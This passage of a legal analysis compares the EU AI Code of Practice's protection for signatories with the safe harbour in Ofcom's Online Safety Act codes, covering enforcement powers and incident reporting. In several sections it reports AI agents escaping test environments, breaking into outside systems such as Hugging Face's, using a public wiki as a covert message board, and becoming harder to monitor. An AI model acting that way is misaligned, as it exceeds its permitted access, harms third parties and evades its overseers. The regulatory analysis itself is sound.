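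The AI Office could still influence a release informally. It will often have a company's framework well before a launch, especially if the company has released models before. Few companies would want to ignore a serious objection from a regulator that can later fine them. The Code also requires companies to describe whether and how governments' views affect their decisions to proceed, though a company may answer that those views have no effect.

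In practice, formal scrutiny has come after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

### Records an official can check and decisions an official must judge

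An official can establish from records whether a signatory met some of its commitments. Others require the official to judge whether the company did enough. Many steps in the process involve both:

| An official can check whether the company | An official must judge whether |
|---|---|
| sent its framework within five business days | the framework is state of the art |
| defined at least one risk tier that the model has not reached | the company's tiers keep the risk acceptable |
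| included test results and samples in its report | the tests brought out what the model can do |
| ran the model in a sandbox | the sandbox was strong enough |
| filed an incident report within the deadline | the company did enough to prevent a similar incident |

A company can be fairly confident about the left-hand column, because dated documents will settle most disputes. It can be less confident about the right-hand column. A signatory can rely on the Code only for the measures it has followed, so if a measure requires "appropriate" safeguards, it must first show that its safeguards were appropriate.

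Suppose two signatories develop models that can help novices make a known biological weapon. One considers the risk unacceptable and withholds its model until it has stronger safeguards. The other decides that only help with new weapons is unacceptable, and releases its model. Both send complete reports on time. The AI Office could still accept the first company's decision and reject the second's, and the second company could not defend its decision by citing a threshold in the Code.

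The standard also rises as research advances, and tests may look outdated within months. Under the Code, appropriate measures will often have to reach the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond what companies generally accept as best practice. If better methods suggest that an earlier risk assessment was materially wrong, the company must update its Model Report.

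This flexibility is reasonable because researchers still disagree about how to measure many of these risks, and a fixed threshold could soon become too lax or too strict. The Code requires companies to document their key decisions and justify their choice of methods. A company that did this carefully and took outside evaluators' findings seriously would be much harder to fault, but its protection would still depend on officials finding its reasoning persuasive.

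Officials also have to rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups and their co-signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. This would help with false or incomplete reports, but it would not settle disputes in which both sides accept the test results and disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

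### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

The Transparency chapter's one commitment is to document the model and keep the documentation up to date. Signatories must give relevant information to companies that build on the model, but the AI Office receives the documentation only if it asks. Signatories must also protect the quality, security and integrity of the information, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The safety chapter covers the extra technical documentation for models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. An official can check compliance with most of these duties by reading the documents.

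The Copyright chapter also has one commitment, to adopt and carry out a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted five copyright measures among the Code's 40. Besides adopting the policy, signatories must collect only content to which they have lawful access, respect rightsholders' refusals when they collect material from the web, reduce the risk of infringing outputs, and give rightsholders a way to complain. Website owners often express a refusal in robots.txt, a file of instructions for web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. The chapter does not affect licences that companies agree with rightsholders (European Commission, 2025, recitals). Companies do not need approval for their copyright policy before they release a model.

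### How the Signatory Taskforce helps interpret the Code

Companies can discuss the Code's open questions with officials in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to help them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs the taskforce. The European Commission's page on the Code links to the Vademecum, which contains the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members.

At the group's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. A company might include one in its framework so that it could change its safety approach if competitors released increasingly capable and potentially unsafe models. The argument for these clauses is that holding back one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But each company could then use another's lower standards to justify lowering its own. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce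 discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office told members that companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

This guidance narrows a gap in the Code, which leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to each company and does not mention marginal-risk clauses. But companies still have to work out which circumstances are exceptional. At the meeting, the AI Office also explained how usage data can help companies assess a model's risks after release. It reviewed what signatories must disclose about their web crawlers, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

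The Taskforce cannot approve a company's framework or change the Act. Under its recitals, the safety chapter should be read in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act, so formal guidance would carry weight in a dispute. A remark at a Taskforce meeting probably does not count as such guidance. Signatories still learn what the regulator is likely to expect, and could cite the discussion as evidence that they acted reasonably.

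Even the more detailed parts of the Code need interpretation. Measure 8.1 requires companies to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks. It contains its own small safe harbour, because the Code presumes that a company meets the measure if it assigns four responsibilities in specified ways, "as appropriate" for its risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) still analyses at length what the measure means and gives companies a detailed checklist.

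OpenAI's arrangements show why a checklist might help. To benefit from the presumption, a large company must assign oversight of systemic risk to a specific committee of its supervisory body, or to one or more "suitable independent bodies". For EU purposes, OpenAI gives this role to the board of OpenAI Ireland. An official could accept that board as a suitable independent body, or could doubt that a subsidiary's directors are independent enough to oversee risks from the wider group's models.

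## What can the EU's AI Office still challenge?

The AI Office can investigate any conduct by a company that signed the EU Code, just as it can for any other provider. Signing only affects the company's defence. A company that carefully followed a measure has a good defence against a fine for neglecting the corresponding duty, but almost none if the Commission finds that its model is dangerous anyway.

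### The powers in force since August 2026

Article 88 of the AI Act makes the Commission the only enforcer of the rules on model providers. It has four main powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must give its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | The provider's answers were insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
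| 93 | Require a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Article 93, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but not with Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. This gap helps providers of the most capable models. To order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model under Article 92 and find "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without that step.

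The AI Office will usually talk to the provider before the Commission orders anything. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments legally binding.

A company may also be fined for ignoring a request, answering inaccurately or refusing access to a model during an investigation, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. Even full compliance with the Code does not protect a company from these fines.

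On 20 July 2026, the Commission adopted a regulation setting out how these cases run. According to Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova, who summarised it for the law firm Sorainen, it covers the appointment of independent experts and the Commission's access to models through programming interfaces, source code and other technical means. It also gives providers rights of defence and access to the case file, protects confidential information, and limits how long the Commission has to impose or collect a fine. With access to the file, a signatory could see and answer the evidence against its own account of a model's risks.

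### How an investigation can start

The AI Office can act on its own monitoring, which under Article 89 includes checking whether providers follow codes of practice. It can also act on outside information, including complaints. Companies that build products on a model have a right to complain about its provider, and must give reasons and identify the provisions they think the provider has broken.

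The AI Office opened channels for such reports when enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). One is for companies that build on a model, and another lets people who work with providers report possible violations securely. A third takes complaints from anyone, but only about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, meaning finished products. Whistleblowers may matter most for the systemic-risk duties, because few outsiders can see whether a company ran the tests it reported.

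The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert need not accuse the provider of breaking a rule. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's page on the group. The panel also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and how well people can still monitor new models. It met again on 23 November, for the first time in person (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

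### Breaking a commitment

Suppose a signatory agreed to have independent evaluators test its model, then released the model without looking for any. The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself an infringement. The AI Office would have to show that the company had also breached the Act, in this case its Article 55 duty to evaluate the model.

The signatory would have a weak defence, because it would have to show that it met the duty in another way, as a company that never signed would. Its best argument is that the Code sometimes requires more than the Act. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing, but does not expressly require outside evaluators. A provider with excellent internal tests might therefore satisfy the Act despite breaking its commitment under the Code. It would still have to explain why it dropped a safeguard it had publicly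 accepted.

If the AI Office had formally asked about the omission under Article 91, hiding it would make the company's position worse, because a misleading answer is a separate ground for a fine. That ground less clearly covers a false statement in a Model Report, which a signatory sends because of the Code rather than in reply to such a request. The AI Office could remove the doubt by asking the same question under Article 91.

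### Keeping a commitment badly

A signatory might run every required test but give its evaluators too little time, or run the model in a sandbox it can escape. The AI Office could again base a challenge on Article 55, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity. It could ask for the test records and, if those were inconclusive, conduct its own evaluation of the model.

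The signatory's defence would depend largely on those records, but because the Code requires so much documentation, they may also contain the best evidence against it. A bad outcome does not prove negligence, so to impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that a careful provider would have noticed the weakness at the time. That would be difficult if the company had recorded why it chose its methods and had dealt with its evaluators' objections. It would be much easier if the evaluators had warned of the problem and the company had released the model unchanged.

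The Commission has already fined a company for this kind of failure under the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and mitigate systemic risks. On 20 July 2026 it fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million. According to Patašiūtė and colleagues' summary of the decision, AliExpress had underestimated the resources it needed to moderate content and had relied on inadequate metrics to judge whether its moderation worked. The case concerned illegal and unsafe goods, where harm is easier to count than it is for an AI model. But it shows that the Commission will examine the quality of a risk assessment, not just whether one exists.

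### A framework that allows too much risk

The AI Office may also think that a company followed its framework but the framework is too permissive. Since the Code lets each signatory set its own limit on acceptable risk, officials would have to argue directly from Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risks.

A signatory would have a fairly strong defence against a fine. It could argue that the Code allowed its choice, that experts disagree about the right threshold, and that the AI Office had received the framework and raised no objection. The last point would not settle the case, because a lack of objection is not approval, but it would make negligence harder to prove, especially if other leading developers had chosen similar limits.

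The defence would weaken if the AI Office told a company that its threshold was too lax, because the company could no longer say that it had no reason to doubt the threshold. The Office could also publish guidance or propose a stricter version of the Code. If the company still refused to change its framework, the Commission would probably have to evaluate the model before ordering better safeguards, because of the gap in Article 93.

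### Duties that the Code does not cover

The Code gives signatories no defence on several duties. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code only for the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1) respectively, and the Code does not cover all of those.

The most important example is the public summary of training content required by Article 53(1)(d). A company that has signed all three chapters of the Code but published no summary is in breach, unless its model is old enough to qualify for the transition period that ends in August 2027. It is less clear whether an incomplete summary is a breach, since the Act requires one that is "sufficiently detailed", but the answer would depend on the Commission's template, not the Code.

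Following the Code cannot excuse a provider that misses the Article 52 deadline for notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk. The provider could argue only about when its model met the condition for notification, or when it should have known that the model would meet it.

Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they put a model on the market. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. Compliance is easy to check because the appointment requires a written mandate. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as such a representative, concluded from the AI Office's first requests that the Office expects providers to have made the appointment by now.

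### A dangerous model from a company that kept every commitment

The Commission can also act against a model whose provider has followed the whole Code. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect the provider of breaking a rule. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require mitigation under Article 93, which also allows it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

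Adherence to the Code is a weak defence against such an order because the order concerns the model's risk rather than the company's conduct. The signatory could challenge the evidence or argue that a lesser step would be enough, and its test results would help with both arguments. The UK scheme is very different, because taking the measures in an Ofcom code counts as compliance.

The same company would be well protected against a fine for its conduct before the order. The Commission would have to identify a breach and show that the company was at least negligent, and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when setting the amount. The company would lose that protection if it ignored the order, because disobeying a measure under Article 93 is itself a ground for a fine.

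The Commission has described recall as a last resort. Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility publicly in connection with specific incidents.

### The first requests for information

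The first formal requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026, while other reports give only the end of August. Mätzler's date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week.

Some requests concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

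- how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers all four. A company that had followed the chapter should have had most of the answers on file.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. The AI Office therefore began with the duty to publish the summary, which the Code does not cover. It could establish a failure to publish by looking at a company's website.

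The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how many were signatories. Virkkunen explained that the safety requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, likewise reports that they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. By this account, the AI Office chose companies based on how much they had already told it, not on whether they had signed the code.

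In practice the two may be hard to separate. The European Commission said in its FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the Code, and that the AI Office had held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025. It called these dialogues its first choice for assessing compliance, but said it might use formal powers where they were not sufficient. Signing probably makes a useful dialogue easier, since signatories already send the AI Office their frameworks and reports. The Commission has separately said that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information.

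OpenAI and Anthropic faced a formal inquiry even though both had signed the code of practice and cooperated with the AI Office. Both gave the Office documents voluntarily after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen did not name the companies in her speech of 14 October, but said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

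The Commission has since asked both companies for more information. Uuk reported on 24 November that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern the quality of a company's assessments, not just whether it filed the right documents, and quality is where adherence to the Code protects a signatory least. No fine or order under Article 93 had become public by early December 2026.

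### The Hugging Face incident as a test of reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This was the first prominent test of whether a signatory would report a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and informed the AI Office.

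Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). His complaint is consistent with OpenAI having reported the incident, if the report came after the post. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company can tell the public first.

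Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not expressly mention cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. Hennis had doubted that the duty applied even in this case. Reporting is the safer choice for a signatory. Under the Commission's reporting template, as under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), while a signatory that does not report could lose the Code's protection on this duty.

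In another case, independent researchers published evidence in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. This time OpenAI had not filed an incident report, a Commission spokesperson confirmed, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, although the AI Office was in contact with the company about the case. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right about what happened, it probably had nothing to report. But the AI Office could not have tested OpenAI's decision not to report until outsiders drew attention to the case.

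Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report, while Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The Hugging Face incident seems to have been the most serious of the known cases, so the pattern of reporting fits that explanation, but it also fits a reasonable view that the others fell below the threshold.

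The Commission has pressed for fuller incident reports but has not announced any breach of the rules. Regnier said that the reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. In September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework to speed up its reporting.

### Whether the Act reaches models under test

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the more basic question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. Lawyers Constantin cites say it does not. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the AI Office could not penalise a company for poor containment during such tests, whether or not the company had signed the Code.

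There are good arguments against reading the exclusion so widely. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify can also arise during training, which would be odd if Chapter V did not apply before release. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions either, though it is not clear that an accidental escape counts as such a test. The exclusion would also be hard to invoke if the model that escaped was already on the market. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship.

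The lawyers' argument seems strongest for an unreleased model that stays inside the laboratory, and weakest once a model has damaged someone else's systems. Only the EU courts can settle the question, but Virkkunen has taken the Commission's side, saying in October that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)).

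The Commission would face another obstacle in fining OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's duties already applied in July, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August, and EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist when the conduct took place. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on failures that continued into August, or on inadequate answers to its later requests.

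### Is enforcement too slow, and the AI Office too small?

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's initial response to the Hugging Face incident as "silence". Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, argued that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". In the November open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

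The charge of silence was fair in July, when the Commission could not yet compel anyone to answer. It is less fair now, because the AI Office sent its first requests within about three weeks of gaining the power to do so and had questioned the two companies at the centre of the incidents by mid-October. The Commission tells its critics that dialogue comes first and that it can use its formal powers if dialogue fails. This approach gets information quickly from companies that want to cooperate, but the public learns little about what the AI Office found or what the companies agreed to change.

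Staffing is the more lasting problem. The AI Office has around 40 safety specialists by each of three counts, which differ slightly in date and in what they include. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. In June, Agence Europe had reported that 40 of 140 staff worked on safety.

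If 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk duties, as the Code's drafters expected, the AI Office has between two and eight safety staff for each. A team of that size can read frameworks and reports closely but would struggle to run its own evaluations of several models at once, particularly when companies release new ones every few months. Touzet concluded that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) also reported that the Office was expected to begin with safety and security problems common to many providers.

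The Commission points to help from outside the AI Office. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser on matters including model testing, and can call on the Scientific Panel. Asked about capacity, Virkkunen cited the support of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. By September ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, Cornelißen reports. The Commission has also proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office to carry out its enforcement work, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

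## What protection do Ofcom's codes give, and where does it stop?

Ofcom must treat a service that takes every applicable measure in its codes as having met the safety duties those measures cover. Signatories of the EU Code have no protection this firm. But the British safe harbour covers only some of the duties in the Online Safety Act, and Ofcom can change what a company must do to keep that protection.

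### What section 49 guarantees

Under section 49 of the Online Safety Act, a provider "is to be treated as complying" with a duty once it has taken the measures Ofcom recommends for that duty that are relevant to its service. A small forum therefore keeps this protection even if it does not adopt a measure meant for large platforms.

Ofcom cannot override this protection by showing that the service is still failing its users, as it could if the protection were only a presumption. Parliament decided this, and when Ofcom published its first codes in December 2024, it accepted in *Our approach to developing Codes measures* that it had "no discretion" over the matter.

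The protection applies to each duty separately. Suppose a video-sharing service takes every recommended measure on complaints but leaves out one on illegal content. Ofcom must still treat it as complying with its complaints duty. The service loses this protection for its illegal content duty, but leaving out the measure is not in itself a breach. Ofcom would have to decide whether the service had met that duty in some other way.

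Section 49 also protects a service accused of removing too much content. Services must have regard to freedom of expression and privacy when they choose their safety measures. A service meets these duties if it takes the recommended measures that contain safeguards for those rights. This protection covers only duties under the Online Safety Act, so the Information Commissioner could still take action against the service under data protection law.

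### Choosing alternative measures

Under section 50 (*Effects of codes of practice*), departing from a code is not in itself a breach, so Ofcom cannot fine a company just for leaving out a recommended measure. It must find that the company failed to meet the underlying duty.

A company that takes alternative measures has more to explain, because it must record what it did and how that meets the duty. It must also have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy. Ofcom must then consider how far the measures extend across all relevant areas of the service, including its algorithms, moderation and user support. Where appropriate, it must also consider whether the measures include safeguards for freedom of expression and privacy.

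According to the *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes*, which the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT) laid before Parliament in 2026, a provider that uses an alternative to the code's measures must demonstrate "equivalent effectiveness". That goes further than the Act, which requires only that the alternative meet the duty. A provider could therefore argue that a less effective measure was still proportionate for its service.

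That argument might not succeed. Section 50 requires Ofcom and the courts to take relevant parts of a code into account, so the recommended measure is the obvious benchmark. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running timeline of the Act, reports that Ofcom expects certain services to use hash matching, or something equally effective, against intimate images shared without consent. Hash matching compares uploads with a database of digital fingerprints of known images.

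A company that disagrees with Ofcom's decision can appeal to the Upper Tribunal. But Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) notes that the tribunal applies the principles of judicial review and does not rehear the merits. Broadly, it asks whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally, so a company is unlikely to win just by persuading the judges that its system was good enough. This limited review makes the safe harbour more valuable to a cautious company, because the safe harbour leaves less to Ofcom's judgement.

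### Duties that the safe harbour does not cover

The Online Safety Act lists the "relevant duties" that a company can meet by following a code, but the list omits some of the Act's most important duties.

| Duty or power | Does following the codes settle the matter? |
|---|---|
| Protecting users from illegal content, and children from harmful content | Yes |
| Letting users report content and complain | Yes |
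| Having regard to freedom of expression and privacy | Yes, if the service takes the measures that contain the safeguards |
| Preventing fraudulent advertising, for certain categories of service | Yes, once the first code on it is in force |
| Assessing risks | No |
| Keeping records | No |
| Reporting child sexual abuse content to the National Crime Agency | No |
| Answering Ofcom's demands for information | No |
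| Obeying a technology notice | No |

The omission of risk assessment from this protection matters most, because Ofcom recommends many measures only for services at medium or high risk of a particular harm, and each service rates its own risk. A service that rates itself too low may conclude that a measure does not apply to it and that it is protected without adopting it. Ofcom can then challenge the assessment itself, which the Act requires to be "suitable and sufficient", and following a code is no defence to that challenge.

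For example, in April 2026 Ofcom told Mega, which owns the file-sharing service Transfer.it, that it had concerns about the service's safeguards and about how Mega had assessed the risk of people using it to store and share child sexual abuse images. Ofcom gave Mega time to fix the problems instead of opening an investigation. Mega redid the assessment and introduced hash matching, and Ofcom took no further action, Reed Smith reports.

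Any regulated service without an illegal content risk assessment is in breach, however closely it follows Ofcom's codes. In a survey of 125 services that Ofcom published in September 2026, 67% said they had completed one. The sample was not representative, but it seems necessary for Ofcom to check. Ofcom (2023), in a roadmap last updated in July 2026, reports that it obtained 104 risk assessment records from providers in 2025. It planned to collect more between May and July 2026.

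### Proving that the company took the measures

A company qualifies for the British safe harbour by taking the measures in Ofcom's codes, not by signing anything. If Ofcom doubts that it took them, the question becomes what each measure requires.

Some measures in Ofcom's codes leave little room for dispute. Ofcom divides its measures roughly into three types, though many combine more than one. It writes specific measures where it has clear evidence that one action works best, as with hash matching for known child abuse images. Outcomes-based measures set a result and let the company choose the method. For example, search services should ensure that illegal content they know about is removed from results or ranked lower. General measures, such as setting performance targets for moderation, give the company the most freedom.

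That freedom leaves a company with less certainty that it has complied. It can show that it runs a hash-matching system, but it may have to defend its choice of performance targets. The EU Code's requirement for "appropriate" safeguards creates the same problem. The problem is smaller in the UK because Ofcom's codes contain more specific measures, and because a company that successfully shows it has followed a measure has nothing further to prove on that point.

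Age checks are an example of a measure that companies can implement badly. Schedule 4 to the Act, *Codes of practice under section 41* (2024), requires Ofcom to recommend checks that are "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child, to keep children away from content such as pornography. In May 2026 Pornhub introduced an age-check process that relies on signals from Apple. Ofcom began investigating Pornhub's provider, Aylo, on 23 September because it was concerned that Aylo had not examined the process carefully enough before adopting it. If the checks turn out not to be highly effective, they will fall short of what the Act and the code call for.

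### How Ofcom can change the measures

The chapter of the Act that begins with *Codes of practice about duties* allows Ofcom to amend, replace or withdraw a code. A company that followed the old version is still protected for its past conduct, but it stays protected in future only if it adopts any new measures that apply to its service.

In June 2025 Ofcom consulted on a large package of additions. It later took two parts out of the package and finished them early.

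| Stage | Hash matching for intimate images | Crisis response | Rest of the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation opened | June 2025 | June 2025 | June 2025 |
| Ofcom published its decision | 18 May 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Ofcom issued the amended codes | 9 September 2026 | 12 October 2026 | Not yet |
| Measures came into force | 30 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Not before January 2027 |

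The crisis measures respond to the public disorder that followed the murders in Southport in 2024. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that providers prepare a protocol for a crisis, which it defines as an extraordinary situation involving a serious threat to public safety. According to DSIT, the threat must be linked to an increase in illegal content or content harmful to children. Services should watch for signs of a crisis, give the police a dedicated contact channel, and review afterwards how well they responded. The measures cover large user-to-user services at medium risk of certain harms, such as terrorism or hate, and services of any size at high risk.

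Suppose a large social network at medium risk of terrorism and hate content had taken every measure in the illegal content code but had no crisis protocol. On 1 November 2026, Ofcom had to treat it as complying with its illegal content duties. That protection ended on 2 November, when the crisis protocol measure took effect. The network could restore it by adopting the protocol, or defend its existing arrangements as alternative measures. Ofcom could not use the new measure to criticise what the network did in October, because section 50 makes a code relevant only to the time when it was in force.

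This was fast for the scheme, but it still took about 16 months from the start of the consultation. Almost five of those months came after Ofcom had decided. Parliament's 40-day period for objecting pauses when both Houses are away for more than four days, as they are every summer.

Ofcom can act quickly once a measure is in force. On 26 October, less than four weeks after the hash-matching measure took effect, it opened investigations into the providers of two adult services. It is examining whether each provider carried out a proper risk assessment and whether it used hash matching "or any alternative". The safe harbour does not cover the risk assessment. On hash matching, a provider that had taken the measure would have a full defence, while one with its own system would have to persuade Ofcom that the system was good enough.

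### Ofcom's other powers

A provider that follows a code must still answer Ofcom's requests for information, and Ofcom penalises not answering separately from any safety failure. In September 2026 it fined the provider of Xgroovy, a pornography site, £700,000 for inadequate age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a formal request on time. It also set a possible daily penalty of £200 until the provider answered.

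These sums are far below the maximum. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and companies or senior managers can also face criminal liability (Computer Weekly, *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list*, 2026). Both limits on fines are higher than the EU's for model providers, so the safe harbour protects a British provider from a heavier penalty than an EU signatory faces, as long as the codes cover the duty in dispute.

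Ofcom can also issue a technology notice under section 121, even without a breach, where this is necessary and proportionate. The notice orders a service to use accredited technology to detect terrorism or child sexual abuse content. A company could cite its compliance with the codes to argue that a notice was unnecessary, but compliance would not make it immune.

This could matter most for private messages. Schedule 4 forbids Ofcom to recommend in a code that services use proactive technology (automated detection tools) to analyse private messages, but a technology notice aimed at child sexual abuse content can extend to them. A messaging company could therefore follow the code in full and later be ordered to do something that no code could have recommended.

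Ofcom cannot yet use this power. It published its final guidance on the power in May 2026, but the Secretary of State must still approve minimum standards of accuracy for the technology, and Ofcom or a body it appoints must then accredit products that meet them.

### If a service finds a serious risk that the code ignores

The provider of a photo-sharing app might carry out a careful children's risk assessment and find that disappearing posts expose many of its younger users to violent videos, which vanish before anyone can report them. The children's code has no measure on disappearing posts. If the provider takes every measure the code recommends for it but leaves the feature unchanged, is it in breach?

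The app has very probably not broken the Act. The Act requires it to take proportionate steps to manage the risks its assessment identified, and on an ordinary reading it has not done so. But section 49 treats it as complying with the whole duty because it took the recommended measures. It has not broken the separate duty to assess risks either, since it found the risk and recorded it honestly.

Ofcom and the government both read section 49 as treating the codes as complete packages. Schedule 4 suggests that Parliament meant this too, because it requires the codes to include measures for every listed area of a service. A lawyer could argue that a code with no measure on disappearing posts contains nothing "for the purpose of compliance" with that part of the duty, so section 49 cannot apply to that part. A weakness of this argument is that section 49 refers to a duty, not to each risk within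 it.

The app is in a weaker position if it simply filed the risk assessment away. After consultation, Ofcom changed its first codes to call for formal accountability, reporting and audit of how a company manages its risks, including those that remain after it has taken the other measures. The codes also expect providers to have regard to the risk assessment when they write their moderation policies. These measures require a company to examine its risks but not to fix them. Still, if they apply to the app and it ignored them, it has not taken every recommended measure, and the full duty applies to it again.

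A competitor that tried harder could be worse off. Suppose it found the same risk with disappearing posts, but replaced one recommended measure on children's safety with its own system, which it considered better. It would lose the automatic protection on that duty, and Ofcom could examine everything it does to protect children, including what it did about disappearing posts. The app that followed the code exactly would keep its protection.

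### The objections of campaigners

Campaigners had raised this problem before the first codes took effect. In February 2025, 11 organisations, including the children's online rights group 5Rights, the children's charity NSPCC and the Online Safety Act Network, sent MPs a joint briefing, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (5Rights Foundation, 2025). They objected that a known risk could remain until Ofcom found a measure for it, even if the service's own assessment had confirmed it. Their examples of features without measures included livestreaming, disappearing content, and prompts that recommend children's profiles to adults.

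The Network had already proposed a remedy, which was to add a measure to the codes requiring every provider to address all the risks it had identified, especially those arising from its service's features. The photo-sharing app would then have been in breach if it did nothing about disappearing posts.

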